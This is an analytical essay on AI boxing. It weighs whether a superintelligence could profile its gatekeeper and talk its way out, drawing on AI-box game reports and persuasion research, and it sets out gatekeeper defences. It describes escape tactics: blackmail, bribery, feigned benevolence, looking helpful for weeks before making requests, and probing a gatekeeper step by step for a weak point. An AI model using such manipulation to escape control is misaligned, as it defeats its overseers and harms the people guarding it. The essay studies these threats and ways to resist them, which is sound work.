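# Personalized persuasion, reading psychology from text, and whether a boxed superintelligence could exploit its gatekeeper

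## The boxed AI, its gatekeeper and the terms of the dispute

AI boxing is a proposal for getting useful work out of a powerful artificial intelligence while limiting its ability to affect the world. The "box" is an arrangement in which builders keep the system on isolated hardware, with no network connection and no machinery under its control, and let a few people communicate with it through a single narrow channel, usually text. In one common version, the AI only answers questions and is called an oracle. The proposal responds to the worry that a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, might have goals that are hostile or indifferent to ours. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference article by Bloom and Multicore on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, names two challenges for any box: stopping the AI from acting on the world directly, and stopping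 it from convincing someone to let it out.

The gatekeeper is the person who talks with the boxed AI and has the power to release it. Engineers can remove a network card but not the gatekeeper, because the AI is useless unless somebody reads its answers. Many versions of the plan also leave release to the gatekeeper's judgement, keeping the AI inside until it has convinced the gatekeeper that it is safe. A dangerous AI could then get out the same way as a harmless one, by being persuasive. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on how to build such containers, concludes that past some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations. For still more intelligent AIs, it recommends great care even with log files.

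### The claim, the objection and a game to settle them

The dispute took its familiar shape in July 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) wrote it up as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI. One speaker suggests running an AI on sealed hardware that lets it communicate only with its programmers. The other claims that an AI smarter than any human would talk its way out, since "Humans are not secure." The first speaker objects that no words could have that effect, because a person can always say no, which doesn't require being clever or winning the argument.

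The second speaker proposes a test, later known as the AI-box experiment. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk only by text. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI, and the gatekeeper wins if they still refuse when time runs out.

Yudkowsky had already played the game twice, with secrecy and a two-hour minimum as the only agreed conditions, before publishing fuller rules. The AI player may lie, threaten and manipulate inside the fiction, but may not offer anything real, such as money or favours, or make threats from outside the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, nor does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may be illogical, drop out of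 character or simply refuse to be convinced, and settles any disagreement between the players about the rules.

Other rules favour the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has supplied one, and the gatekeeper cannot reply that the patients died. The gatekeeper also decides alone whether to release the AI, with no committee or real friends to consult. A real project could require several people to agree to a release, and the game does not test that arrangement.

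### The record, and why nobody can read it

Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky would have owed them $10 and $20 respectively if they had held out, but both released him. He told the mailing list that the July game lasted about four hours because the gatekeeper kept listening after the minimum time had passed. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three more games. People had begun offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he won, though they seemed to him more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first of these three games, lost the next two and stopped playing.

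Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three wins would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of humanity, which they were not. Both losses came with large sums at stake, but so did one of the wins.

Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games with no time limit and against subjects he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore credit him with winning many of them, but not all. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes Tuxedage's early loss as the AI and then a win against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. The other win in the title came from playing gatekeeper. By the time of the SoundLogic game, Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper could no longer do other things during the game or answer every message with "k". Tuxedage lost the next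 two games as the AI, one of them after two and a half hours and some 13,000 words. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who had thought losing impossible describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake.

*The AGI Containment Problem* says others replicated Yudkowsky's result, which is generous because players choose whether to write up their games. A reader of the engineer's account, who had once won easily as gatekeeper, wondered how many such predictable wins go unreported. Tuxedage also called a win for the AI player the exception. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half, but any such estimate can draw only on reported games.

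The rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. On 9 July 2002 Yudkowsky gave the reason, which was that everyone who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that, and would go on believing themselves safe. He has a point, because an AI player facing a different gatekeeper might have tried something different. But the secrecy makes the results much harder to interpret, especially as evidence about personalized persuasion. An outsider cannot tell whether a gatekeeper lost to an argument that would work on most people, lost to pressure on a private weakness, or did not care very much about $10. After the second game Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked how committed the gatekeepers had really been, and suggested that third parties question them in public beforehand. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and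 did it "the hard way". He also calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yudkowsky aimed the game at people who said they could not imagine anything an AI could say that would move them. A single honest defeat of such a person still shows that people can be persuaded by a message they could not imagine. Finding out how often a persuader would succeed, and by what means, requires experiments with a comparison group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four such experiments. Software randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic, so differences between the groups measure persuasion. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or a machine, whereas a gatekeeper would know and would be on guard.

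People disagree about whether this still matters in practice. The engineer who lost to Ra points out that OpenAI and Google gave their models internet access within months of launching them. One reader replied that staff at AI companies still read a new model's output and decide whether to release it, which is much the same job as the gatekeeper's.

### The rejoinder and its three links

Yudkowsky's dialogue says the AI would get past a flat refusal by making the person want to release it, but does not explain how. Proponents grant that people can refuse and that a stock appeal will often fail, but reply that a superintelligence would study its particular gatekeeper and find an appeal that works on them, even if it would work on no one else. Tuxedage says similarly of the game that there is probably no easy universal trigger for controlling people, but there may be a difficult, "subjective"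 one, and the AI player's task is to find it.

Two views compete with the rejoinder. One is that a prepared gatekeeper could hold out even against an AI that knew them intimately. The other is that AI persuades through arguments and information that work on nearly anyone, so knowing the listener adds little. The second view does not help defenders of boxing, because if general arguments are enough, the AI can get out without learning anything about its gatekeeper.

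The rejoinder holds only if the AI can infer a profile of the gatekeeper, use it to write a more persuasive message, and with that message get the gatekeeper to release it. Researchers have studied each step, but mostly separately and with different measures of success.

A profile is whatever a persuader knows or has inferred about one person, such as age, personality, values or stated opinions. Colin Hales, an early critic, remarked on the mailing list that an AI able to understand its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never have been boxed. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but noted that some people would train an AI on the outside world first and box it afterwards. Such an AI would know a great deal about people in general, but might have to learn about its gatekeeper from the conversation alone. The engineer who lost to Ra observes that Ra knew its opponent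 well, and that an AI with access to years of private chat logs would too. Someone would have to give the boxed AI those logs.

Much of the research on inferring psychological traits from writing or online behaviour uses the Big Five, the standard personality model, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone who plans carefully and never misses a deadline would probably score high on conscientiousness. Researchers compare the inferred scores with questionnaire scores and report the correlation, written r. It is 0 when two measures are unrelated, 1 when they move together perfectly, and negative when one falls as the other rises. If a program guesses extraversion from people's emails with r = 0.4, its guesses account for 0.4 squared, or 16 percent, of the variation between people, and it will misjudge many individuals.

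The profile then has to yield a better message than the best one the AI could have written for anybody. Whether it can depends heavily on how much the effect of the same message differs from person to person. If an appeal moves everyone equally, no profile can improve on it. Experimenters often ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in percentage points, so a move from 50 to 56 is reported as 6 percentage points, although it is a 12 percent increase. If a general message moves people 6 points more than reading nothing and a tailored one moves them 7 points more, personalization has added 1 point.

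Errors in the profile also reduce the gain from tailoring. In a simple case where a trait follows a bell curve and the benefit of a matched message grows in proportion to the trait, a persuader whose estimates correlate with the trait at r = 0.4 gets only 40 percent of the benefit that perfect knowledge would bring.

Finally, the AI has to get the gatekeeper to open the box. A gatekeeper may come to like the AI, or half believe it, and still keep the box shut. Breaking the one rule a person is there to keep is a much bigger step than agreeing a little more with a statement. Studies of behaviour count acts such as purchases, and some compare groups by an odds ratio, which is the odds of acting in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 20 people in 100 act after a tailored message and 10 in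 100 after a general one, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90 and the odds ratio is 2.25, although the share who acted is only twice as large.

In one real case, talking with an AI led someone to act. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose job was to check whether the conversational language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, came to believe that it was sentient and went public. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treats this as inadvertent persuasion by the system. That makes it a poor example of profiling, because it involved no deliberate search for his weak spot, and he did not release anything. SoundLogic released the AI within the game, but after some thought no longer stood by the decision and described it as more of a phase. If the box were real, a temporary change of mind might last long enough for the gatekeeper to release the AI.

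### Three ways to fit a message to a person

Personalization means changing a persuasive message to fit a profile of its recipient, and the results depend on what the profile contains. Demographic personalization uses facts such as age, sex, education or political party. An AI that knew only that its gatekeeper was a sixty-year-old parent might talk about medicine and grandchildren. Much political and commercial microtargeting, which tailors messages to narrow groups or individuals using data about them, uses such facts.

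Psychological targeting instead tailors a message to a person's inferred traits or motives. The AI might present release as a bold step into the unknown to a gatekeeper high in openness, and as a duty to the sick to one high in conscientiousness. This comes closest to what the rejoinder describes, because the AI would be using a trait or motive the gatekeeper had not disclosed and perhaps had not noticed.

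An AI can also fit its message to the reasons a person has just given. If the gatekeeper says that nobody has verified the AI's goals, it can talk about verification instead of the gatekeeper's grandchildren. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used this method in all its studies. The model received each participant's stated position on a conspiracy theory, along with the participant's own description, and then argued for or against the theory. Because every conversation started this way, the design cannot separate the effect of the description from the effect the arguments would have had alone. Any competent debater also responds to the reasons people give, and doing so doesn't require finding a hidden weakness. A success of this kind therefore fits the view that AI persuades by argument at least as well as it fits the rejoinder.

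## The case that a superintelligence could find each gatekeeper's weakness

The best-known warnings about boxed AI are mostly about a superintelligence's ability to manipulate people in general, and contain little about individual gatekeepers. The rejoinder's narrower claim, that a superintelligence would study its particular gatekeeper, needs different evidence. That claim appears mainly in technical writing on AI boxes and in the accounts of people who have played the AI-box game.

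### From insecure humans to a particular guard

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker who distrusts boxes says that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human can "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The dialogue does not describe the AI studying the person at the other end. Yudkowsky calls the takeover claim very strong, and a gatekeeper's defeat in the game would not establish it. People may be open to messages they cannot imagine without being open to takeover by any sufficiently clever correspondent.

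The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that an AI could use its watchers' reactions to manipulate its way out of confinement. A 2009 blog report of one of his talks, *the leakproof singularity*, describes a plan to prevent this by creating AIs inside simulated worlds. People would watch the simulation, but the AIs would get no information from outside, including how the watchers reacted. Chalmers concluded that nobody could seal off a useful AI so completely, since just observing it lets information out.

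Chalmers expected an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans to have many ways to argue for its release, such as pointing to the diseases it could cure. He thought a far more intelligent AI could straightforwardly reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which messages were likely to persuade people to release it. It would learn much of what it needed from human writing, even if nobody ever spoke to it. This argument relies on psychology that humans share, so the AI could succeed without knowing whether its own gatekeeper is vain or lonely.

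The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats manipulation as one tool among several in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists it with hacking and strategy as a "superpower" that could help an AI escape human control. *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), an item on the news site Hot Air, quotes Bostrom as saying that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". He suggests it might develop ways to trick any human gatekeepers. In 2012, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg listed ways an oracle AI might get out, including blackmail, bribery and pretending to be benevolent. They also listed giving answers that subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to the AI's release, which would not require finding anybody's weakness.

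These claims differ a good deal in strength. Chalmers says that a vastly superior AI will leave its box if it wants to and can communicate with people. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper on the theoretical limits of containment, attributes to Bostrom the milder claim that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety. If Bostrom is right, a box might still hold for years.

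Computer scientists who write about boxing AI come closer to the individual version. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) formalized Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for container software that resists information leaks, cyberattacks and social engineering (manipulation of the staff).

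*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of safety research, describes how an AI could analyse its guards' cultural background, knowledge, training, state of mind, beliefs and biases, and use what it found to manipulate them through deception, friendship, blackmail or bribery. This is close to the argument that a superintelligence could find each gatekeeper's weakness. But guards at one laboratory would largely share some of these characteristics, such as their training, and an AI could exploit those with a message written for the whole staff.

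### The argument in four premises

Assembled from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. People differ in what moves them, so an appeal that leaves most gatekeepers cold may win over one of them.
2. A gatekeeper's writing reveals enough of these differences for a careful reader to build a useful profile.
3. A superintelligence would read the signs, and write to suit them, better than any human could.
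4. For any given gatekeeper, the channel can carry some message, or series of messages, that would lead that person to open the box, and the AI could find it in time.

Hardly anyone disputes the general empirical claim that people differ, but the argument needs different appeals to work best on different people. Suppose instead that some people are simply easier to persuade than others, whatever the appeal. Knowing who they were would greatly help an AI that could choose its gatekeeper. A boxed AI has to work on whoever sits down at the terminal, so it would learn from a profile only how hard that person was to persuade.

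Differences between people can also count against the AI. A reader of Tuxedage's account recalled, from an "extremely fallible memory", a series of games in which every gatekeeper released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman. She thought the whole field of AI was immoral and eventually refused to discuss the matter. If people differ enough for a peculiar appeal to work on one of them, some may well be impossible to persuade.

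Researchers have also measured how much a person's writing reveals about their personality traits, but not how much it reveals about what would make them let an AI out of its box.

The claim that a superintelligence would do all this better than any human follows largely from the definition of the word. A superintelligence outperforms people at "almost" every intellectual task, which presumably includes judging character and writing persuasively, though "almost" leaves room for exceptions. *Superintelligence 8* notes that AIs might have very different skill profiles, so one could be very good at mathematics and bad at judging people. But an AI good enough at AI research might then build the social skills it lacked.

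Another of Tuxedage's readers suspected that winning AI players must be using some kind of real-world blackmail, but was "reasonably sure" that an actual superintelligence could talk its way out, as could Hermes, Anansi or "any other godlike entity". If superintelligence means something godlike, this conclusion is true by definition, and we learn little from it about a machine that a laboratory might build.

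The remaining claim is that some message would work on this particular gatekeeper and that the AI could find it. If the gatekeeper is allowed to release an AI that seems safe, such a message almost certainly exists, because an unsafe AI could fake the evidence of safety. If the gatekeeper has orders never to release anything, nobody knows in advance whether any message would work.

The AI would also have to find the message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try on a person. The AI would have to test candidates on its own model of the gatekeeper and send only those that did well. Its success would then depend on how accurate the model was. The AI would have seen the gatekeeper chat, ask questions and perhaps lose their temper, but since it would never have seen them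 open a box, it would have very little evidence about what would make them do so.

### Why proponents distrust average effects

Persuasion researchers usually show a message to many strangers and report the average change in their opinions. People who argue that a superintelligence could find each gatekeeper's weakness have several reasons to think these averages make a boxed AI look safer than it is.

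An average effect doesn't show how much each person's view changed. If agreement with a statement rises by 2 percentage points, every listener may have moved by 2 points, or 2 listeners in 100 may have gone from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the other 98 stayed where they were. The second possibility matters to anyone guarding a dangerous AI, because a gatekeeper could be one of those two. The average also describes the effect of one message sent to everyone, whereas a boxed AI would choose the message it expected to work best on its gatekeeper.

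The AI may also have time to try repeatedly. A conversation in an experiment usually lasts minutes, while a gatekeeper might work with the same AI for months, and the AI has to succeed only once. If it had a 1 percent chance of success each day, its chance of having got out after *n* days would be 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 26 percent after 30 days and 84 percent after 180.

The calculation assumes that each day brings the same chance of escape regardless of what happened before, and that may be badly wrong. The 1 percent could instead reflect differences between people. If one gatekeeper in a hundred would give in on the first day and the other ninety-nine never would, the chance that the AI has escaped is 1 percent after the first day and still 1 percent after half a year. Failed attempts may also put a gatekeeper on guard, lowering the daily chance. Long exposure is dangerous if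 the gatekeeper's resistance varies, as it might after a bereavement or several nights of poor sleep, or if the AI gets better at persuasion.

Proponents expect a superintelligence to get better at finding the gatekeeper's weaknesses as they talk, because every reply reveals something about which appeals interest the gatekeeper and which annoy them. Chalmers's plan to hide the watchers' reactions would have prevented this learning. Letting the gatekeeper converse with the AI removes that protection, since each question the gatekeeper types is a reaction.

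Gatekeepers can learn too. In the comments on the LessWrong essay *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter grants that somebody who knows a system well can have a large effect on it, but adds that active controllers with tighter feedback loops can compensate. A gatekeeper who notices a growing fondness for the AI and asks a colleague to take over for a while is such a controller. Gatekeepers have direct access to their own moods, which the AI must guess from text, but the AI can do far more thinking between messages.

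### What AI players say about knowing the gatekeeper

Some people who have played the AI side of the game say that knowing the particular gatekeeper helps. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers never to play against a friend, partly because a friend knows more about them and can tailor arguments better, and partly because gatekeepers feel more empathy for a friend. A participant in the discussion of Tuxedage's games claims that most winning strategies between strong players depend on personal information about the gatekeeper. Outsiders cannot check this without transcripts.

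Other parts of Tuxedage's advice suggest a more general skill. Tuxedage urges AI players to write a script beforehand, because the game leaves no time to think. A script can draw on what the player already knows about an opponent, but it cannot adapt much to their replies. Tuxedage also suspects that writers of persuasive fiction would do much better than most, and novelists move thousands of readers they have never met.

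Defenders of the rejoinder can fairly answer that a superintelligence would not be short of time and could improvise, which a human player has to avoid. But winners can't easily explain their own success, because they can't replay the game with the same gatekeeper, who would remember the first one, to test whether an appeal written for anybody would have worked as well.

### An AI that starts out knowing nothing about its keeper

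A boxed AI might start out knowing nothing about its gatekeeper, unlike a friend who plays the AI and has known the gatekeeper for years. Its builders could withhold the gatekeeper's name, history and private messages. *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on controlling an AI's capabilities, describes limiting an AI's information as one form of "stunting", or deliberately keeping it less capable. According to the summary, a strong AI may infer a great deal from what looks like very little information, and an AI stunted enough to be safe may not be very useful. Chalmers worried that even an AI confined to a simulated world might learn about its makers from quirks in that world's design.

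A toy example suggests how quickly an AI that knew nothing about its gatekeeper might find the gatekeeper's weakness. If exactly one of 1,000 possible appeals would work, trying them blindly would take about 500 attempts on average. If each exchange let the AI rule out half of the remaining appeals, it would need at most ten exchanges, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A reply in ordinary prose can carry much more information than a yes or no, so under these assumptions one afternoon's conversation might be enough.

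This argument depends on a gatekeeper's everyday remarks being good clues to the one appeal that would make them break their most important rule. If the clues are poor, each exchange rules out far less than half of the possibilities. A cautious gatekeeper may also write very little or stick to technical questions. An early mistake could end the attempt, because an opening that charms one person might lead another to switch the machine off. An AI that knew nothing about its gatekeeper would therefore have good reason to spend its first weeks answering questions helpfully and asking for nothing, which is also how a safe AI would behave.

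Followers of the game have discussed two versions that could show how much advance knowledge of the gatekeeper helps the AI player. In one, the AI player knows who the gatekeeper is and may research them online beforehand. In the other, a third party pairs up two strangers who know nothing about each other. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from a 30 percent one would take roughly 90 games of each version, far more than even Justin Corwin's long series.

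### From "better than any human" to "good enough"

Even if a superintelligence were the best judge of character and the most persuasive writer that has ever existed, it might not get out. Being better than every human persuader doesn't guarantee that it could overcome the gatekeeper's resistance. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player cannot beat a careful ten-year-old, because careful play on both sides always ends in a draw. In chess, even the best humans play far from perfectly, and computers have long been able to beat them all. The definition of superintelligence does not settle whether persuasion is more like noughts and crosses or chess.

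One of Tuxedage's readers proposed a variant of the AI-box game in which the player must find a two-year-old who hates them and convince the child to eat vegetables. Someone pointed out in reply that a two-year-old is far less intelligent than an adult and can still resist persuasion through sheer pigheadedness. The comparison weakens the rejoinder in particular, because parents know their children extremely well, have years to work on them and still fail to get them to eat vegetables.

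The comparison with a toddler has limits. Parents do sometimes win, and the AI needs to win only once. Toddlers also hold out partly because arguments mean nothing to them, whereas a gatekeeper who follows the AI's reasoning may feel obliged to answer it. The same discussion includes the suggestion that people in that community lose as gatekeepers because they are too capable of taking arguments seriously. If that is right, a gatekeeper's intelligence is little defence and may even be a liability.

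People may also be too unpredictable for a better model to help beyond a certain point. A commenter under *superintelligence is not omniscience* says it is hard to know in advance how well a greater intelligence could model extremely complex, chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast of someone's state of mind doubled every day, knowing their present state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days.

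Nobody has shown that minds are unpredictable in this way in the respects that matter to a persuader, and people are predictable in some ways, such as how they vote. An AI in conversation could also correct its forecast after every reply. Unpredictability would therefore disrupt a detailed plan made months ahead more than it would protect a gatekeeper who talks to the AI every day.

A superintelligence could be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade a gatekeeper, so proponents also need evidence about how persuadable people are. The AI-box games provide some. Human players have won against gatekeepers who were sure they would refuse. A persuader better than any human could presumably win against the same people, provided that their resolve in a game resembles their resolve at a real terminal.

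Such wins are the exception, however, and a laboratory would presumably try to hire gatekeepers who had beaten every human opponent. The games do not show how much more skill it would take to persuade such a person, or whether any amount would be enough.

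## The case that a prepared gatekeeper could hold out against an AI that knows them

Understanding why someone refuses doesn't always reveal a way to change their mind. Sceptics can therefore grant that a superintelligence would understand its gatekeeper extremely well and still doubt that it could persuade them. In the text of his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues that even if Stephen Hawking had spent his career studying the motives of cats, he could not have talked his own cat into its carrier.

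The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that people, unlike cats, routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a text channel is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail them. That is true of people in general, but a gatekeeper could resolve not to release the AI whatever it writes. Sceptics can also argue that some people are impossible to persuade, that the AI would see too little of its gatekeeper to exploit them, and that a laboratory need not rely on one person.

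### People whom no message would move

The rejoinder fails if there is even one person whom no message would persuade to release the AI, provided the laboratory can find that person and make them the gatekeeper. Nothing known about psychology implies that everyone would give in to some message.

Some people are confident that no human could talk them into releasing the AI. In the discussion of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one commenter offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 on it, so a challenger would break even by winning one game in eleven. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept, but did not rule out losing to a superintelligence.

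The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, an account that *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes. They make the broader prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI has already overtaken expert humans at changing opinions, but people can change an opinion without acting against their interests. The prediction may not cover the gatekeeper, because someone who opened the box would probably believe that doing so was in everyone's interest, including their own.

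In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky tells confident gatekeepers that failing to think of a convincing argument only means they have searched for one and not yet found it. A commenter in *AI box*, a discussion of what an AI might say if it had one chance to avoid destruction, argues that being able to think up a reason to resist anything an AI might say doesn't mean a person facing a real AI would resist everything. Both points are correct, but neither shows that a successful message exists for every gatekeeper.

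A laboratory would struggle to identify an immune person. If a candidate withstood 30 independent attempts, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that the chance of success per attempt was below about 10 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 percent would take about 300 failed attempts. Even then, the candidate might not have met a good enough persuader.

### A refusal that does not depend on the argument

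A gatekeeper who can be swayed by arguments can still keep the box shut by deciding beforehand that nothing the AI says will count as a reason to open it. One LessWrong commenter planned to answer every offer by saying that it might well be true, but the AI was staying in the box regardless, and expected two hours of boredom. Another said they would tell a real AI that its case sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask other clever people whether they agreed.

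The game makes the second plan impossible. Yudkowsky's rules bar advice from real friends, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. A laboratory could allow both the advice and the delay, so its gatekeepers would have defences that the losing gatekeepers lacked.

There is a good case for refusing to follow an argument one cannot answer, though doing so may look irrational. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to those rebuttals. Alexander concluded that, on ancient history, feeling convinced by an argument gave him no evidence that it was true. He now agrees that such arguments make sense but refuses to change his mind.

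Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, supports him. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If a safe AI and a dangerous one would each produce a convincing case for release 90 percent of the time, hearing such a case leaves the chance that the AI is safe at 50 percent. If the safe AI would produce one only 60 percent of the time, because it tries less hard to get out, the chance falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40 percent, and the convincing case becomes a reason to keep the AI boxed.

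Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit beforehand, give half-hearted replies to hard questions and keep repeating to themselves that they must not lose. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* calls it surprising that a few hours' talk could wear down anyone's commitments when "Just Say No" wins the game, and suggests that the world would look different if it were that easy. One reader of the engineer's account compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and almost never get out. Someone who had worked in a hospital system replied that escapes do happen, citing a patient who had slipped away from an escort, though that patient evaded the escort rather than persuading them.

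The policy has drawbacks. It keeps a safe AI in the box too, unless the laboratory can judge safety without relying on what the AI says. It also covers only release, so a gatekeeper can follow it and still grant the AI's other requests. In one game, a gatekeeper kept the AI in for two hours and twenty minutes by stalling, checking with imaginary colleagues and declaring proposals illegal. That counted as a win under the rules, but by then the AI player had obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere, which a real laboratory would hardly have called a victory.

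Proponents reply that a policy can fail if the person keeping it comes to doubt it. The engineer who lost to Ra knew that the rules allowed stubborn refusal and still gave in, though that game was a weak test of preparation because the engineer had not bothered to prepare. SoundLogic, who lost to Tuxedage, had gone in curious about what sort of argument might work. Preparation doesn't guarantee success for the AI player either. *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* describes one who devised a new strategy for the game and lost.

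An AI that knew its gatekeeper well could attack their reasons for keeping the policy instead of arguing for release. If they kept it out of loyalty to their colleagues, it could suggest that the colleagues had changed their minds. If they feared a catastrophe, it could describe one that only a free AI could prevent, and ask whether the people who wrote the policy had foreseen it. A gatekeeper who has sworn never to weigh arguments for release may still think it reasonable to discuss what the policy is for. The safest version of the policy therefore has to forbid that discussion too, at least with the AI.

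### How much preparation helps

Every gatekeeper knows that the AI may try to persuade them, and experiments suggest that knowing this helps a good deal but is not enough by itself. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with language models instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, views moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60 percent). In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant further difference.

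*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults. A chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When participants could also read its instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Knowing the chatbot's purpose protected people, but the label probably did nothing because at least 98 percent of every group recognized that they were talking to an AI anyway.

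The chatbot still swayed people who had just read its instructions. Unlike a gatekeeper, though, they had no duty to resist it and nothing to lose by agreeing. Other differences favour a boxed superintelligence. The chatbot wasn't told which disclosure each person had seen, so it could not adapt to the wary ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the effect of such disclosures may weaken as people get used to them, and a gatekeeper's job might last for months.

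Time to prepare can also help the gatekeeper. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) reviewed research from psychology, marketing and political communication. They report that a warning works better when some time passes before the message arrives, because people use the delay to prepare counterarguments. People can also resist without answering the other side, by going over their own reasons or reminding themselves that they are confident and will not change their minds. Tuxedage essentially recommends this second approach to gatekeepers.

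Committed people can hold to a position even when they cannot refute the facts against it. One study in the review looked at strongly committed supporters of President Clinton after they heard about his affair with Monica Lewinsky. They began to give less weight to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence and leadership, especially when the news was hardest to deny. A gatekeeper committed to keeping the AI boxed might likewise concede the AI's point and decide that it mattered less than the rule against release. But the same tendency would help the AI if the gatekeeper became committed to the AI instead.

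The review also suggests how a skilled persuader might get past these defences. Pressure makes people push back to protect their freedom, so an AI that begged or threatened could make its gatekeeper more stubborn. People argue less with stories, because the intention to persuade is less obvious. An AI that knew its gatekeeper could avoid the pressure they resented and choose stories they enjoyed.

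Laboratories could also train gatekeepers by inoculation, a method that goes back to the psychologist William McGuire. People meet a weakened form of a persuasive attack to prepare them for the real one. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed that this works in many settings and that the resistance extends to arguments the training did not mention. That matters for boxing because nobody can rehearse an argument that only a superintelligence would think of. In a field experiment on YouTube, about 5.4 million people saw 90-second videos that demonstrated emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. Gatekeepers could train in a similar way through practice games against weaker AIs and humans playing the AI, but these games, like the videos, would cover only tricks that humans already understand.

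The evidence is less encouraging when the persuader knows something about the target. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies comparing political ads tailored to people's personalities with other ads, with and without a pop-up warning. The tailored ads kept their advantage despite the warnings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether AI shopping assistants could steer 2,012 people towards sponsored products. It concludes that disclosures modelled on those of online shops do too little to make the steering visible.

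*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* offers some hope, because a short exercise in reflecting on their own personality made people better at spotting ads aimed at it. A laboratory could show gatekeepers their own profiles, so that a vain gatekeeper would be suspicious of flattery. The gatekeeper might still be swayed by flattery they recognize.

These experiments suggest that a prepared gatekeeper is considerably harder to persuade than an unprepared one. They don't show that preparation would cancel the advantage an AI gains from knowing the gatekeeper, because none of them gave a conversational AI a profile of people who had decided in advance to refuse.

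### What the AI can see of its gatekeeper

The AI can use only the information that reaches it, and its builders control much of that information. If a gatekeeper answers every request for release with the same sentence, those answers reveal nothing about them, because any gatekeeper following that policy would type the same thing. The refusal policy therefore also keeps the AI from using those answers to build a profile.

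Limiting the gatekeeper to a few standard replies would by itself be a much weaker protection. A free choice among four replies conveys up to 2 bits. Placing someone in one of ten bands on each of the Big Five traits takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>5</sup>), or about 16.6 bits, so nine replies could in principle be enough. In practice the AI would need many more, because each reply would be a poor clue to personality. Short replies protect the gatekeeper only to the extent that they depend little on who is giving them.

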